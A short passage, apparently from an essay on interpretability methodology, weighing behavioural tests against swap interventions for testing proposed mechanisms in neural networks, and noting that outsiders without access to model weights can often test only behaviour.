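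Behaviour can rule out mechanisms as well as suggest them. An error that a proposed mechanism can't produce counts against it as much as a failed swap intervention does, provided the researcher has worked out the mechanism's prediction correctly. Behavioural tests often leave several mechanisms possible, but so do interventions.

The choice also depends on what each test requires. A swap may provide hundreds of times as much evidence as a prompt, but it needs the network's weights and a hypothesis about where to patch. Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many leading models don't release the weights, so outsiders can often test only behaviour. For them, 195 well-chosen lists are the better experiment because they can't perform a swap.
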